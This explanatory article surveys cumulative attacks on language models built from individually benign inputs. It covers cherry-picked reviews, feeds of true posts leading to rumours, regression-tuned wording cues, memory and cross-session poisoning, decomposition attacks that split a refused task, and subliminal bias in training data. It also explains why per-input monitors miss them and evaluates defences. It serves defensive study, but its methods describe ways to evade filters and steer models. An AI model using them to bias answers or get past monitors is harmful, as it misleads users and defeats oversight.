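# Cumulative attacks on language models using individually benign inputs, and the defences against them

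## What a cumulative attack is and why checking inputs one by one misses it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A cumulative attack on such a model relies on the combined effect of several inputs, each of which a careful reviewer would rightly allow if they saw it alone. The reviewer is usually another program, and these programs commonly check one input at a time.

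For example, an operator might want its travel assistant to recommend hotels impartially. A traveller asks the assistant to choose between two hotels, the Harbour and the Station, and it reads forty notes from past guests before answering. All forty are true, but someone with a stake in the Harbour picked them, so the notes about the Harbour mention the breakfast and the view, while those about the Station mention the lift that broke in March. The assistant recommends the Harbour. None of the notes contains an instruction, and a reviewer checking any one of them alone would have no reason to remove it.

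### What the model reads and what the filter reads

A model's context is the text it reads before producing its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history as parts of it. The travel assistant's system instructions, or system prompt, are the operator's standing orders, including the one about impartiality. The message history holds the earlier turns of the conversation, and the guest notes arrive as documents.

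Many models now run as agents, working in a loop where they can call tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Each tool's result joins the context for the next step. An agent may save notes to a file and load them days later, which gives it a lasting memory. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages and act on one another's outputs. Anthropic describes helper agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or two thousand to a lead agent, which reads only that summary.

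The software around the model assembles all this into one long text. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls this software the harness. Labels may mark which part came from the operator and which from a stranger, but in the standard design of these models every token can influence how the model processes every other, so the forty notes affect the answer jointly.

A content filter, a classifier that allows or blocks an input or output based on its content, often gets far less. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a commercial example, takes the user's prompt and a list of documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, it returns one yes or no for the prompt and another for each document. Given forty guest notes, it would return a verdict on each note but none on the set.

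The way a filter calculates risk can have the same effect. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, compares each sentence of an incoming text with twenty known attack phrases and uses the highest similarity as the risk score for the whole text. Because the sentence scores are not added together, forty sentences that score 0.2 each give the text a risk score of 0.2, the same as one would.

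Some filters read more than one message at a time. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which screen traffic for dangerous content, judged inputs and outputs separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a version that read each output together with its input cut testers' successful attacks by more than half, but needed 50% more computation. Three questions from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) help in assessing any monitor: which part of the exchange it reads, when it checks, and how it turns what it reads into a score.

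### Inputs that are harmless one at a time

An individually benign input is one that a careful reviewer or filter, seeing it alone, would be right to let through. This definition excludes two better-known attacks in which a filter makes a mistake.

One attack is the hidden instruction, or prompt injection, such as a line in a guest note telling the assistant to ignore its operator and book the Harbour. The other is the disguised request, where a user wraps something forbidden in a role-play or a cipher. Microsoft says its filter looks for both but will not catch everything. Still, in both attacks the item itself contains something that a better filter of the same kind could detect, and deleting that item would end the attack.

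A cumulative attack usually survives the loss of any one piece, even though some pieces have more influence than others. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this on 223 misleading social-media feeds made of true posts. They deleted the post in each feed that, shown alone, pushed the model hardest towards the false conclusion. On average across six models, this reversed a verdict of "true" in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random.

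The same researchers ran the closest real test of something like the hotel notes. One model selected true fragments about a news event, arranged them as posts to lead a reader towards a rumour that no post stated as fact, and checked them against the sources. A second model read the feed, wrote up its conclusions, and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. In a feed about the siege of a Sydney café, some posts described hostages at the windows and another gave a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models tested each accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours.

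Much of the effect came from how the posts were arranged. On rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the full procedure reached 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single agent working from one prompt. The mechanism also differs slightly from the hotel example. The guest notes shift the balance of evidence, while the Sydney posts leave a gap for the model to fill. A fact-checker reading the notes or posts one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

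Individually benign inputs can influence a model's answer without being evidence for it. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) study cues, which are choices of content or wording that slightly change the model's answer even though they neither instruct the model nor bear on the question. One example of a cue is whether an irrelevant story calls the morning air "cool and crisp" or "refreshingly cool".

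*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) puts the general idea formally. An attack is locally benign *for a given view* if every fragment is benign in that view while the assembled whole is malicious. So the same fragments can be innocent to a filter that reads one and glaring to a filter that reads all of them. The paper also defines a stricter condition. Let P_att be the distribution of what the filter sees at one position in an attack, and P_ben the distribution at that position in innocent traffic. The attack is ε-locally indistinguishable if, at every position,

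TV(P_ben, P_att) ≤ ε,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The filter raises a flag" is such an event. If ε is 0.02, then no rule applied to that fragment alone can flag attacks more than two percentage points more often than it flags innocent text. More training does not help, because the fragment does not contain the missing information.

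### Where the effect builds up

Cumulative attacks differ in where the pieces come together, and that decides which defences have any chance.

| Where the effect builds up | Hotel version | Does the model's own behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | The assistant reads forty selected notes before one answer | Yes, while the notes are in the context |
| In lasting memory | Over several weeks it saves many small entries in the Harbour's favour and later loads them | Yes, in later conversations as well |
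| Across a group of agents | One agent summarises reviews, another compares prices, a third recommends; each passes on a slight tilt | The final recommendation changes; any one agent may act much as usual |
| Outside the system | A rival asks for the price of one room on one night, 365 times, and compiles the price list that the assistant refuses to hand over | It need not |

Influence can build up in a model's context without an attacker. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion with another model, and found that models' tool choices changed too. Starting a new conversation with an empty context removes this influence, because the model itself has not changed.

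Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the earlier pieces if the system has lasting memory, because old entries come back into the context even if the user only asks a polite question about hotels. The pieces can also arrive far apart. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks spread over more than fifty sessions, with one innocuous fragment in each.

A group of agents can cause harm without any of them doing anything unusual before the last step. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* considers systems in which a planner divides a job among specialists, some of which gather information while others draft text. The harm appears only when a final agent combines their work and acts on it.

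The price list is a harmless stand-in for a different kind of problem, the decomposition attack, in which someone splits a task that a model would refuse into requests it accepts and then combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with access to two models. The strong model refuses the harmful task, while the weak one would comply but lacks the knowledge. The attacker therefore gives the strong model innocent-looking parts of the task and has the weak one combine the replies. This does not change how the strong model behaves, since it can answer each part exactly as it would for a student.

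This is easy to confuse with the other three. Training a model to resist persuasion, or wiping its memory, might protect the impartial recommendation but would do nothing about the price list. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Pramod and colleagues also use "decomposition attack" for cases where a user gives all the sub-requests to one agent in one conversation and the agent itself carries out the full harmful task. In those cases the pieces appear together in the context, and a monitor that reads the agent's actions could detect the attack.

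### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Log-odds measure how strongly a model leans towards one of two answers. If the probability of an answer is p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 6% gives log-odds of ln(0.06 / 0.94), or about −2.75, and a probability of 50% gives log-odds of zero.

Log-odds are useful here because small effects can be added together. Suppose the assistant starts with a 6% chance of recommending the Harbour and each note adds 0.25 to the log-odds. The first note raises the chance to only 7.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. Eleven notes bring it to 50%, and twenty-two to 94%. Real inputs are less regular. Hu and colleagues found that acceptance of rumours peaked with feeds of intermediate length and fell with longer ones, so more material does not always persuade more.

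The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves what the study defines as success. If the Harbour's promoter tries 50 sets of notes and the assistant recommends the Harbour in 35 cases, the rate is 70%. That rate should be compared with a baseline, since the assistant might have chosen the Harbour in 25 of the 50 cases anyway. The rate also depends on how a study defines success. *ChannelGuard* counts an attack as successful when a harmless marker phrase appears in the final answer, whereas Hu and colleagues count runs in which the model accepts the rumour, so their rates are not comparable.

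The false-positive rate is the share of innocent requests or users that a defence wrongly flags. A defence that flags five of every thousand innocent users has a rate of 0.5%. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or 3,800 in a million, and that its newer system refused 0.05%, or 500 in a million. False positives limit how strict a filter can be when it checks inputs one by one. With a 1% false-positive rate per input and independent errors, it would flag at least one input in about a third of all innocent batches of forty.

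AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random innocent case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold the operator chooses. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two innocent cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Brown and colleagues ran a standard filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, on single prompts and obtained an AUC of 0.71 for conventional jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safety training) but 0.60 for the pieces of split-up tasks. AUC doesn't measure timing, though, and Pramod and colleagues object that a flag raised after data has been stolen counts as much as one raised in time.

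### Stateless and stateful defences

A stateless defence judges each request alone. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* describes ordinary guardrails as stateless, with no memory of earlier turns, earlier sessions or sibling agents. Such a defence can't catch the rival compiling a price list, because the rival's 212th request can match an ordinary guest's question word for word.

A stateful defence uses earlier requests as well as the current one. Brown and colleagues kept up to thirty of each user's most suspicious past prompts and gave them to a classifier along with the new prompt. With the larger Llama-3-70B as the classifier, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The method depends on tying requests to a stable account. Any running score also needs a threshold, and a patient attacker can try to stay under it.

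Whether a filter keeps state is separate from how much it reads at once. A filter that reads all forty guest notes together and then discards them is stateless, but it could still detect that they all favour the Harbour. It is harder to say whether it should flag them, because the Harbour may really be the better hotel.

Hu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to detect misleading feeds by measuring how unevenly individual posts moved a model. They set a threshold that only about 10% of short, plain control feeds exceeded. But 81% to 100% of narratives whose conclusions the posts fully supported also exceeded it, because good evidence can move a model in much the same way as clever selection.

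The provenance of the hotel notes, the record of where they came from and what they passed through, would settle the matter. Forty compliments from forty unconnected guests deserve more weight than forty that came through the Harbour's marketing agency, even if the wording is identical. Some defences therefore do not depend on recognising a bad input. Quarantine keeps untrusted material where it cannot directly steer decisions, tools or lasting memory. The analysis of trust relationships examines the standing rules and habits by which one agent accepts information or instructions from another source.

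## Irrelevant wording that adds up within one prompt

A filter that read all forty guest notes together could at least detect that they favour the Harbour. Reading everything together helps much less against the cues that Boix-Adsera and Tessler studied in August 2026. Someone chooses many small details of wording so that their slight effects all push a model towards the same answer, and together they settle it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler call this effect model hypnosis. The cues all sit in one prompt, which still looks like a dull story, or a list of animals, followed by an unrelated question. A reader cannot see the effect in the text because it depends on how a particular model responds to the wording.

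### Prompts with interchangeable parts

The experiments start from a prompt template, a fixed text with slots. Each slot has its own set of possible fragments, and choosing one for every slot gives a complete prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler built four families of cues this way.

| Cue family | What varies | Slots | Options per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Which animals appear in a list, and where | 10 | 200 |
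| Paraphrases | How each sentence of a short story is worded | 20 | 10 |
| Typos | Which slip, if any, each sentence of the story contains | 20 | 6 |
| Metadata | The values in a block of technical data about the request | 12 | 6 |

The story describes a woman walking along a woodland path on a cool morning. A typo option swaps, drops or doubles a letter, or leaves out a capital or a full stop. The metadata resembles what a server might attach to a request, with fields for region, language and priority.

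Each cue is followed by one of three questions, each with two permitted answers. The questions ask whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm if that prevents five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious. Four families and three questions make 12 settings. The cue's wording is irrelevant to the question. For instance, whether a squirrel "darted quickly" or "zipped" across the trail makes no difference to the ethics of harm.

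### Estimating what each cue does

Twenty sentences with ten wordings each allow 10²⁰ versions of the story, far too many to try. Boix-Adsera and Tessler therefore tested whether they could predict a prompt's effect by adding up separate contributions from its parts. Write s for a prompt, s₁ to s_L for the fragments in its L slots, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the two answers. The measured quantity, ℓ(s), is the log-odds of y⁺ against y⁻, and the additive approximation to it is

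ℓ̂(s) = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L).

Here β₀ is a baseline, and β_i(s_i) is the score of the fragment in slot i. If "zipped" had a score of 0.3, using it would add 0.3 to the log-odds, however the other nineteen sentences were worded.

To estimate the scores, the researchers ran 12,000 random prompts in each setting on each of 16 open models, which ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. They could read the probability of each answer from the model's output, so one run per prompt was enough. They fitted the scores by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. In the paraphrase family, each wording appears in about 1,200 of the 12,000 prompts, so even a small effect is detectable. Scores are harder to estimate in the animal family, which needs one for each of 200 animals in each of ten positions, because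 each combination appears in only about 60 prompts.

The formula fit well. On prompts held out from the regression, it explained a median of about 75% of the variance in log-odds. The middle 90% of cases ranged from 54% to 93%, with typos tending toward the low end and metadata toward the high end.

Some of the remainder comes from interactions between cues. To measure this exactly, Boix-Adsera and Tessler limited each slot in a ten-animal list to two options and tested all 1,024 possible lists. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the separate effects of single animals accounted for 87.3% of the variance, and adding the effects of particular pairs brought the total to 96.8%. Most of what the formula leaves out is therefore simple interactions between pairs.

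### Choosing cues that point the same way

Once the scores are known, finding an extreme prompt mostly means picking the highest-scoring fragment in each slot, or the lowest. Such a prompt is very different from the random ones used to fit the formula, so the formula might have failed to predict its effect. The researchers checked this by drawing prompts increasingly weighted towards high or low scores, and the measured log-odds often stayed close to the predictions. They then ran the hundred best candidates in each direction and kept the most extreme.

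The gap in log-odds between the two winners was, on average, about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. A toy example shows how a gap that large can arise. Suppose a prompt has twenty slots, each with two possible wordings, one adding 0.25 to the log-odds and the other subtracting 0.25, and the model is otherwise undecided. Random choices mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only 0.25 × √20, or about 1.1, and most random prompts leave the probability between 25% and 75%. Deliberate choices can move the total anywhere from −5 to +5, a range of about nine standard deviations, which takes the probability from below 1% to above 99%. Only about one random prompt in a million would reach the top of that range, so a developer who tested a few thousand random wordings would probably conclude that the model was only mildly sensitive to wording.

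A large range could still come from one powerful fragment with nineteen passengers. To check this, Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated an effective number of slots. Let g_i be the difference between the scores of the two fragments that the top and bottom prompts use in slot i. Then

L_eff = (Σ g_i)² / Σ g_i².

L_eff is 20 if all twenty slots contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. Four slots contributing 5, 1, 1 and 1 give an L_eff of 64/28, or about 2.3.

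The effective number was 17.6 out of 20 for paraphrases on Gemma-2-9B with the question about consciousness, 16.9 out of 20 for typos on Qwen3-8B with the question about harm, and 9.3 out of 10 for animals on Qwen2.5-32B, also with the question about harm. These effects are cumulative. The metadata family is the exception, with 4.0 out of 12 on Qwen3-14B when the model had to choose between 5 and 7. Much of that effect came from the priority field, whose possible values include the number 5. A digit that matches a permitted answer is closer to ordinary suggestion than to a hidden cue, so the metadata results on this question deserve less weight.

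### The arithmetic of a six-sentence story

In one small example, Qwen3-8B read a six-sentence version of the woodland story, followed by the question about causing one harm to prevent five. The probability that it answered "yes" was 6.0% with the original wording and 99.93% with another wording of the same six sentences.

In log-odds, the answer moved from −2.75 to 7.26. The shift is therefore about 10.0, which comes to 1.67 per sentence on average. If every sentence contributed exactly that much, the probability would climb like this:

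| Sentences reworded | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.75 | 6% |
| 1 | −1.08 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 3 | 2.26 | 91% |
| 4 | 3.93 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.59 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 7.26 | 99.93% |

The table uses equal steps for illustration, not the fitted values, and the real sentences surely differ in their effects. Even so, one average step alone leaves "no" three times as likely as "yes".

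However, a cue that raises an answer's probability from 6% to 25% is not very weak. With only six slots, each cue has to produce a large shift. If the same total shift were spread over twenty sentences, each would need to add about 0.5 to the log-odds, and the first would raise the probability from 6% to between 9% and 10%.

A third wording of the story had the opposite effect, lowering the probability of "yes" to 0.000024%, a log-odds of about −15.2. The highest and lowest log-odds differ by more than 22, even though the story contains no information about the question.

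### Other models, and models that reason first

An attacker might not be able to send thousands of test prompts to the model they want to influence, so Boix-Adsera and Tessler took the extreme prompts found on each of the 16 models and ran them on the others. For most pairs of models, the prompt tuned to raise an answer still raised it relative to the prompt tuned to lower it, most reliably when both models belonged to the same family. Across all pairs, the result was clearly better than chance for animals and for some of the paraphrase and metadata settings. This is a weak test, however, because prompts with no influence on the second model would pass it half the time, and a prompt can pass without changing the model's usual answer.

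Reasoning before answering did not protect models in these tests, even though the list of animals had nothing to do with the question. Because a model's reasoning differs from run to run, the probability of its final answer can't be read directly. The researchers instead recorded which answer each random prompt produced, fitted the scores to those yes-or-no outcomes, and tested the best candidates again. They then measured the final probabilities with 100 new runs per prompt, because reusing the runs that selected the prompts would have made chance results look like part of the effect.

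| Model and reasoning setting | Cue | Answer counted | Lowest | Highest | Random prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (low, medium and high) | Animals | "Yes", it is conscious | 0% | 100% | 2,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | Animals | 5 rather than 7 | 1% | 99% | 8,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (low) | Typos | "Yes", the harm is right | 31% | 87% | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees that the harm is right | 8% | 76% | 6,000 |

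With 100 runs, a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, all four pairs of prompts reversed the model's usual answer. The GPT-5.6 Sol test used a cue family outside the main twelve settings, a list of abstract nouns, and a reworded question.

Some of these cues are less irrelevant than they first appear. The list that led Claude Sonnet 5 to say it was conscious included a chimpanzee, a whale and a dolphin, while the opposite list had a ladybug and an armadillo. On Qwen2.5-32B, wasps, vipers and vultures went with approving of the harm, and penguins and red pandas with rejecting it. Such lists might slightly influence a person too. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may have a weak but genuine association with one of the answers, which would also help explain why the cues carry over between models. It is harder to see how leaving a letter out of "squirrel"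 could be associated with approving of harm, so the typo result on GPT-5.6 Terra is perhaps the most surprising of the four, although its range is the narrowest.

### How far the results reach

In all the experiments, the model had to choose between two answers, usually by giving a single word or digit. The additive formula does not currently cover longer responses, such as a three-paragraph comparison of two hotels, which can vary in many more ways. The researchers think the formula could extend to richer answers but did not test this.

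The questions also have no agreed answer, which matters more. A large shift in log-odds may not change a model's usual answer. If the model starts at −12, a shift of 10 brings it to −2, where it still gives the original answer 88% of the time. Before spending money on the commercial models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran 100 random prompts in each setting to see where the model was undecided, then chose three settings where it was. This was a sensible way to save on queries, but it means the flips in the table come from settings where the answer was easier to change.

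A model's trained refusal of a plainly dangerous request is probably much more settled than its preference for 5 over 7. The study did not test refusals, tool use or any harmful action. Its results give good reason to distrust a model's close calls, such as an even choice between two hotels, but are much weaker evidence that a woodland story could override safety training.

The attack is also limited by the number of prompts it needs. The scores in each setting apply to one question and one model, and estimating them took between 2,500 and 20,000 prompts for the reasoning models. The attacker also needs to know roughly what question will follow and to control a fair amount of the text before it. A hotel that writes its own description meets both conditions. It could try out wordings on a free open model and hope they also work on the travel assistant, though the tests of transfer covered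 only models that answer without reasoning.

### The counterpart in training

Small effects can add up in the same way when a developer trains a model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on those lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) explain it with an approximation in which the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p, under a standing instruction s, is an inner product of two vectors: log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩. If an instruction such as "love owls" makes a response slightly more likely, the response's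 vector points slightly in the instruction's direction, and training on thousands of such responses adds up these small effects. To test this, they selected examples from an ordinary preference dataset by that criterion alone, and a student trained on a selection containing no Spanish began to answer in Spanish. Their effect carried over between model families, whereas the number lists of Cloud and colleagues worked only when teacher and student came from the same or a closely matched base model. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, but Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, obtained it with full fine-tuning when they planted the bias directly in the teacher's internal activations.

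### Rewriting, averaging and retraining as defences

Boix-Adsera and Tessler list four possible remedies for model hypnosis: putting inputs into a standard form, paraphrasing them at random, averaging the model's predictions over several equivalent versions of the input, and training the model to ignore irrelevant features. They are pessimistic about all four and think a solution will need new ideas. But their own evidence is one small experiment, which is much more relevant to some of the remedies than to others.

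In that experiment they reworded the sentence around a list of ten animals in fifteen ways. They ran the same 1,000 lists under the original sentence and each rewording, on one Qwen and one Llama model, always with the question about 5 and 7. Each rewording raised or lowered the log-odds for all the lists together, but the differences between lists hardly changed. The slope relating a list's combined animal scores to the answer stayed between 0.44 and 0.46 on Qwen and between 0.44 and 0.48 on Llama. A list that favoured 5 more than another under the original sentence could therefore be expected to do so by about the same margin under each rewording.

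Paraphrasing the text around a set of cues therefore does not weaken them. This is bad for defenders, and it also means that an attacker need not know the exact wording of the surrounding prompt. But the experiment left the cues themselves unchanged, since a faithful paraphrase of a list of animals has to name the same animals.

When the cue is the wording, a paraphrase replaces it, which should help a great deal according to the additive formula. The two extreme prompts lie about ten standard deviations apart, so each is roughly five from the middle. A rewriter that chose every sentence's wording independently of the original would produce an ordinary random prompt, usually within two standard deviations of the middle. The attacker would lose control of the answer, although it would still depend partly on chance.

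Real rewriters are unlikely to be so independent. They are usually language models, and a model asked to reword a stilted sentence may well return another stilted sentence. A rewriter can also add cues of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model instructed to love dolphins paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and other models checked that the meaning survived. A student model trained on these paraphrases chose the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles and not statistically significant for owls.

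In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for training data. They planted hidden sympathies in a set of short answers to everyday instructions and had GPT-5.1-mini reword every answer before training. Paraphrasing helped in most cases but did not reliably remove the sympathies. In GPT-4.1 mini, the share of replies naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite was 24% after rewording, compared with 78% when the defence deleted a tenth of the data at random. In the larger GPT-4.1, it was 60%, compared with 80%. For one target, the United Kingdom, the rate in GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 52%.

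These training results may not carry over to prompts. When Cloud and colleagues put the owl teacher's numbers in a model's context instead of training it on them, its favourite animal didn't change. But the training results do show that a paraphrase can preserve a text's meaning and still pass on a bias, so a defender who paraphrases prompts would have to measure how much of the attacker's influence survives.

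Putting prompts into a standard form should work well wherever one exists. A spelling and punctuation checker would remove nearly all the typo cues, and an operator can strip out metadata that the model does not need. Ordinary prose has no standard form, so to give all 10²⁰ versions of the woodland story the same wording, a program would have to reduce them to a bare list of facts and write the story afresh. Boix-Adsera and Tessler go further and suggest that, if nothing else works, agents may have to exchange messages in a formal or semi-formal language, which would leave less choice of synonyms.

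Averaging over several versions has the same strengths and weaknesses as a single paraphrase but uses more compute. Averaging the log-odds over sixteen versions takes sixteen model runs, and it cuts the random spread to a quarter if the versions differ independently. Any cue that all the versions share, such as the animals in a list, keeps its full effect.

The different versions might be more useful for detection. If a prompt's log-odds are five standard deviations from the mean for its paraphrases, someone has probably tuned the wording. This check would also miss the animals, and an operator would have to repeat it for each question that mattered.

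The remaining remedy is to change the model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond the same way to a question with and without a misleading addition, such as a user saying which answer they like. One method trains the model to reproduce its own answer to the clean question, and another trains it to match its internal activations on that question. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to the additions. However, the additions were explicit hints and jailbreak texts, each strong enough to work alone.

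Such training may not fully cover cues that the developer did not anticipate. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the method on two small models, always placing the training cue before the question. All four reduced the influence of that cue, but they had less effect on five other kinds. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect on either model. The models also became less likely to follow correct hints. This could be a serious loss when a user offers a relevant argument, though not with irrelevant wording, which is never evidence for anything.

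An attacker who stacks wording cues can choose from an enormous number and put them almost anywhere, so the weak transfer that Gupta and colleagues found is a real obstacle. Consistency training also needs a clean version of each prompt to copy from. Deleting "I like answer A" or an irrelevant story easily produces one. The hotel's description is harder to clean, because the sentences that give the price and the distance to the beach also carry the cues.

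## Views that shift through ordinary reading and discussion

Facts and arguments, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the beach, are often good reasons for a model to change its answer. Their combined effect is therefore harder to judge than that of irrelevant wording, which should never change an answer. In November 2025, Geng and colleagues studied this effect without an attacker. They let models debate, read and do research, then checked whether the models' views had changed.

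### Ask, let the context build up, ask again

In the experiment, the researchers ask a model a question with an empty context, give it work that fills the context, and then ask the same question again. They define a shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with nothing else in the context, to p(y | x, c), the probability after the model has accumulated context c.

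The researchers measured the model's views in two ways: by its stated view, for instance whether it supports or opposes a ban on single-use plastics, and by its choice of tool during a task, such as disposable or reusable utensils. They used a second model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which position each choice implied.

The context came from four kinds of task. In debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds using a single technique: relevant facts, social norms, shared values, empathy or the opinions of respected figures. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*. In the research condition, a model searched the web on the same topics and wrote a report.

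The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of tool choices.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
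| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Presenting facts was the most effective technique for changing GPT-5's stated views, though the other four also changed more than 60% of them. Reading usually moved stated views towards the politics of the text. Research moved them less, probably because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, and therefore have much less of the original text in context.

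A model's stated views and its tool choices often change by different amounts. After its own research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated views but 9.9% of its tool choices. Some of the changes in tool choice may be run-to-run variation, but an operator who only asked an agent for its opinions could miss a real change in its behaviour.

The contrast between debate and reading is less clean than it looks in the table, because the questions differed. The debate and persuasion conditions used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, and the researchers picked safety questions that one model would answer and another would refuse. The reading and research conditions used 51 political survey questions. Claude often refused the safety questions, which tended to persuade its partner that the request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's large shift may have been towards caution.

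### How much the amount of text matters

Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with two to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated views shifted early and then levelled off, while their tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. With the conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger shifts.

*AMEL* (2026) tested whether a run of earlier verdicts biases a model's next one, using between 5 and 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of them the same. The bias did not grow with the number of verdicts. A limit on conversation length might therefore do little to prevent shifts that happen in the first few turns.

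Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text caused the shift by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each question and asking the model again. With three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4's stated view shifted in 90% of cases after it read the full text, and also in 90% after it read the text without the 200 most relevant sentences. Removing those sentences would therefore not have worked as a defence. Geng and colleagues concluded that the shift came mainly from the broader framing of the text, but Grok 4 also shifted in 90% of cases when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part seems to have been enough.

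The subject of the material still matters. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), the answers of five open models shifted towards the side whose arguments the models were given. The answers supported that side less often when the arguments were about an unrelated question.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the study exactly on 2026 models. The closest experiments use different questions and methods, so they can show that newer models' views still shift, but not whether they shift more or less than GPT-5's did.

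*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges of texts, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trivial changes, such as asking again, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted pushback altered 25% to 71%, and a persuader model that adapted its arguments over ten turns altered 62% to 91%. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure, which raises all these rates. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model when asked again but the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure, so repeating a question is a poor test of whether a model will keep its answer under pressure.

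By contrast, Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that models rarely changed their answers after discussion. Committees of two or three models, some made up entirely of GPT-5.6 models, answered 50 survey questions on political and social issues and then replied to one another's arguments. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

The difference probably comes more from the setup than from the models' age. Geng and colleagues told their debaters to take sides and persuade each other. Qian's models formed their own opinions first and restated their choice at every turn, which may have made them less likely to change it. In the two open models whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the chosen option stayed close to 1 once the model had stated it.

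Models also differ in the positions they end up holding. In the long debates in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they started on, while Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position throughout.

Conversation can lead models to abandon even basic facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. The researchers challenged five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by appealing to friendship or raising general doubts about knowledge. Some newer models resisted for longer, but none of the five facts survived every conversation.

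### Telling learning from manipulation

A changed answer may be an improvement, since a model should be able to change its mind when given a good argument it had not considered. One of the moral dilemmas in the study by Geng and colleagues is whether a hospital should move a ventilator to a patient with a better chance of survival. Such questions have no agreed answer, so a shift rate of 54.7% does not measure how many of the changes were mistakes.

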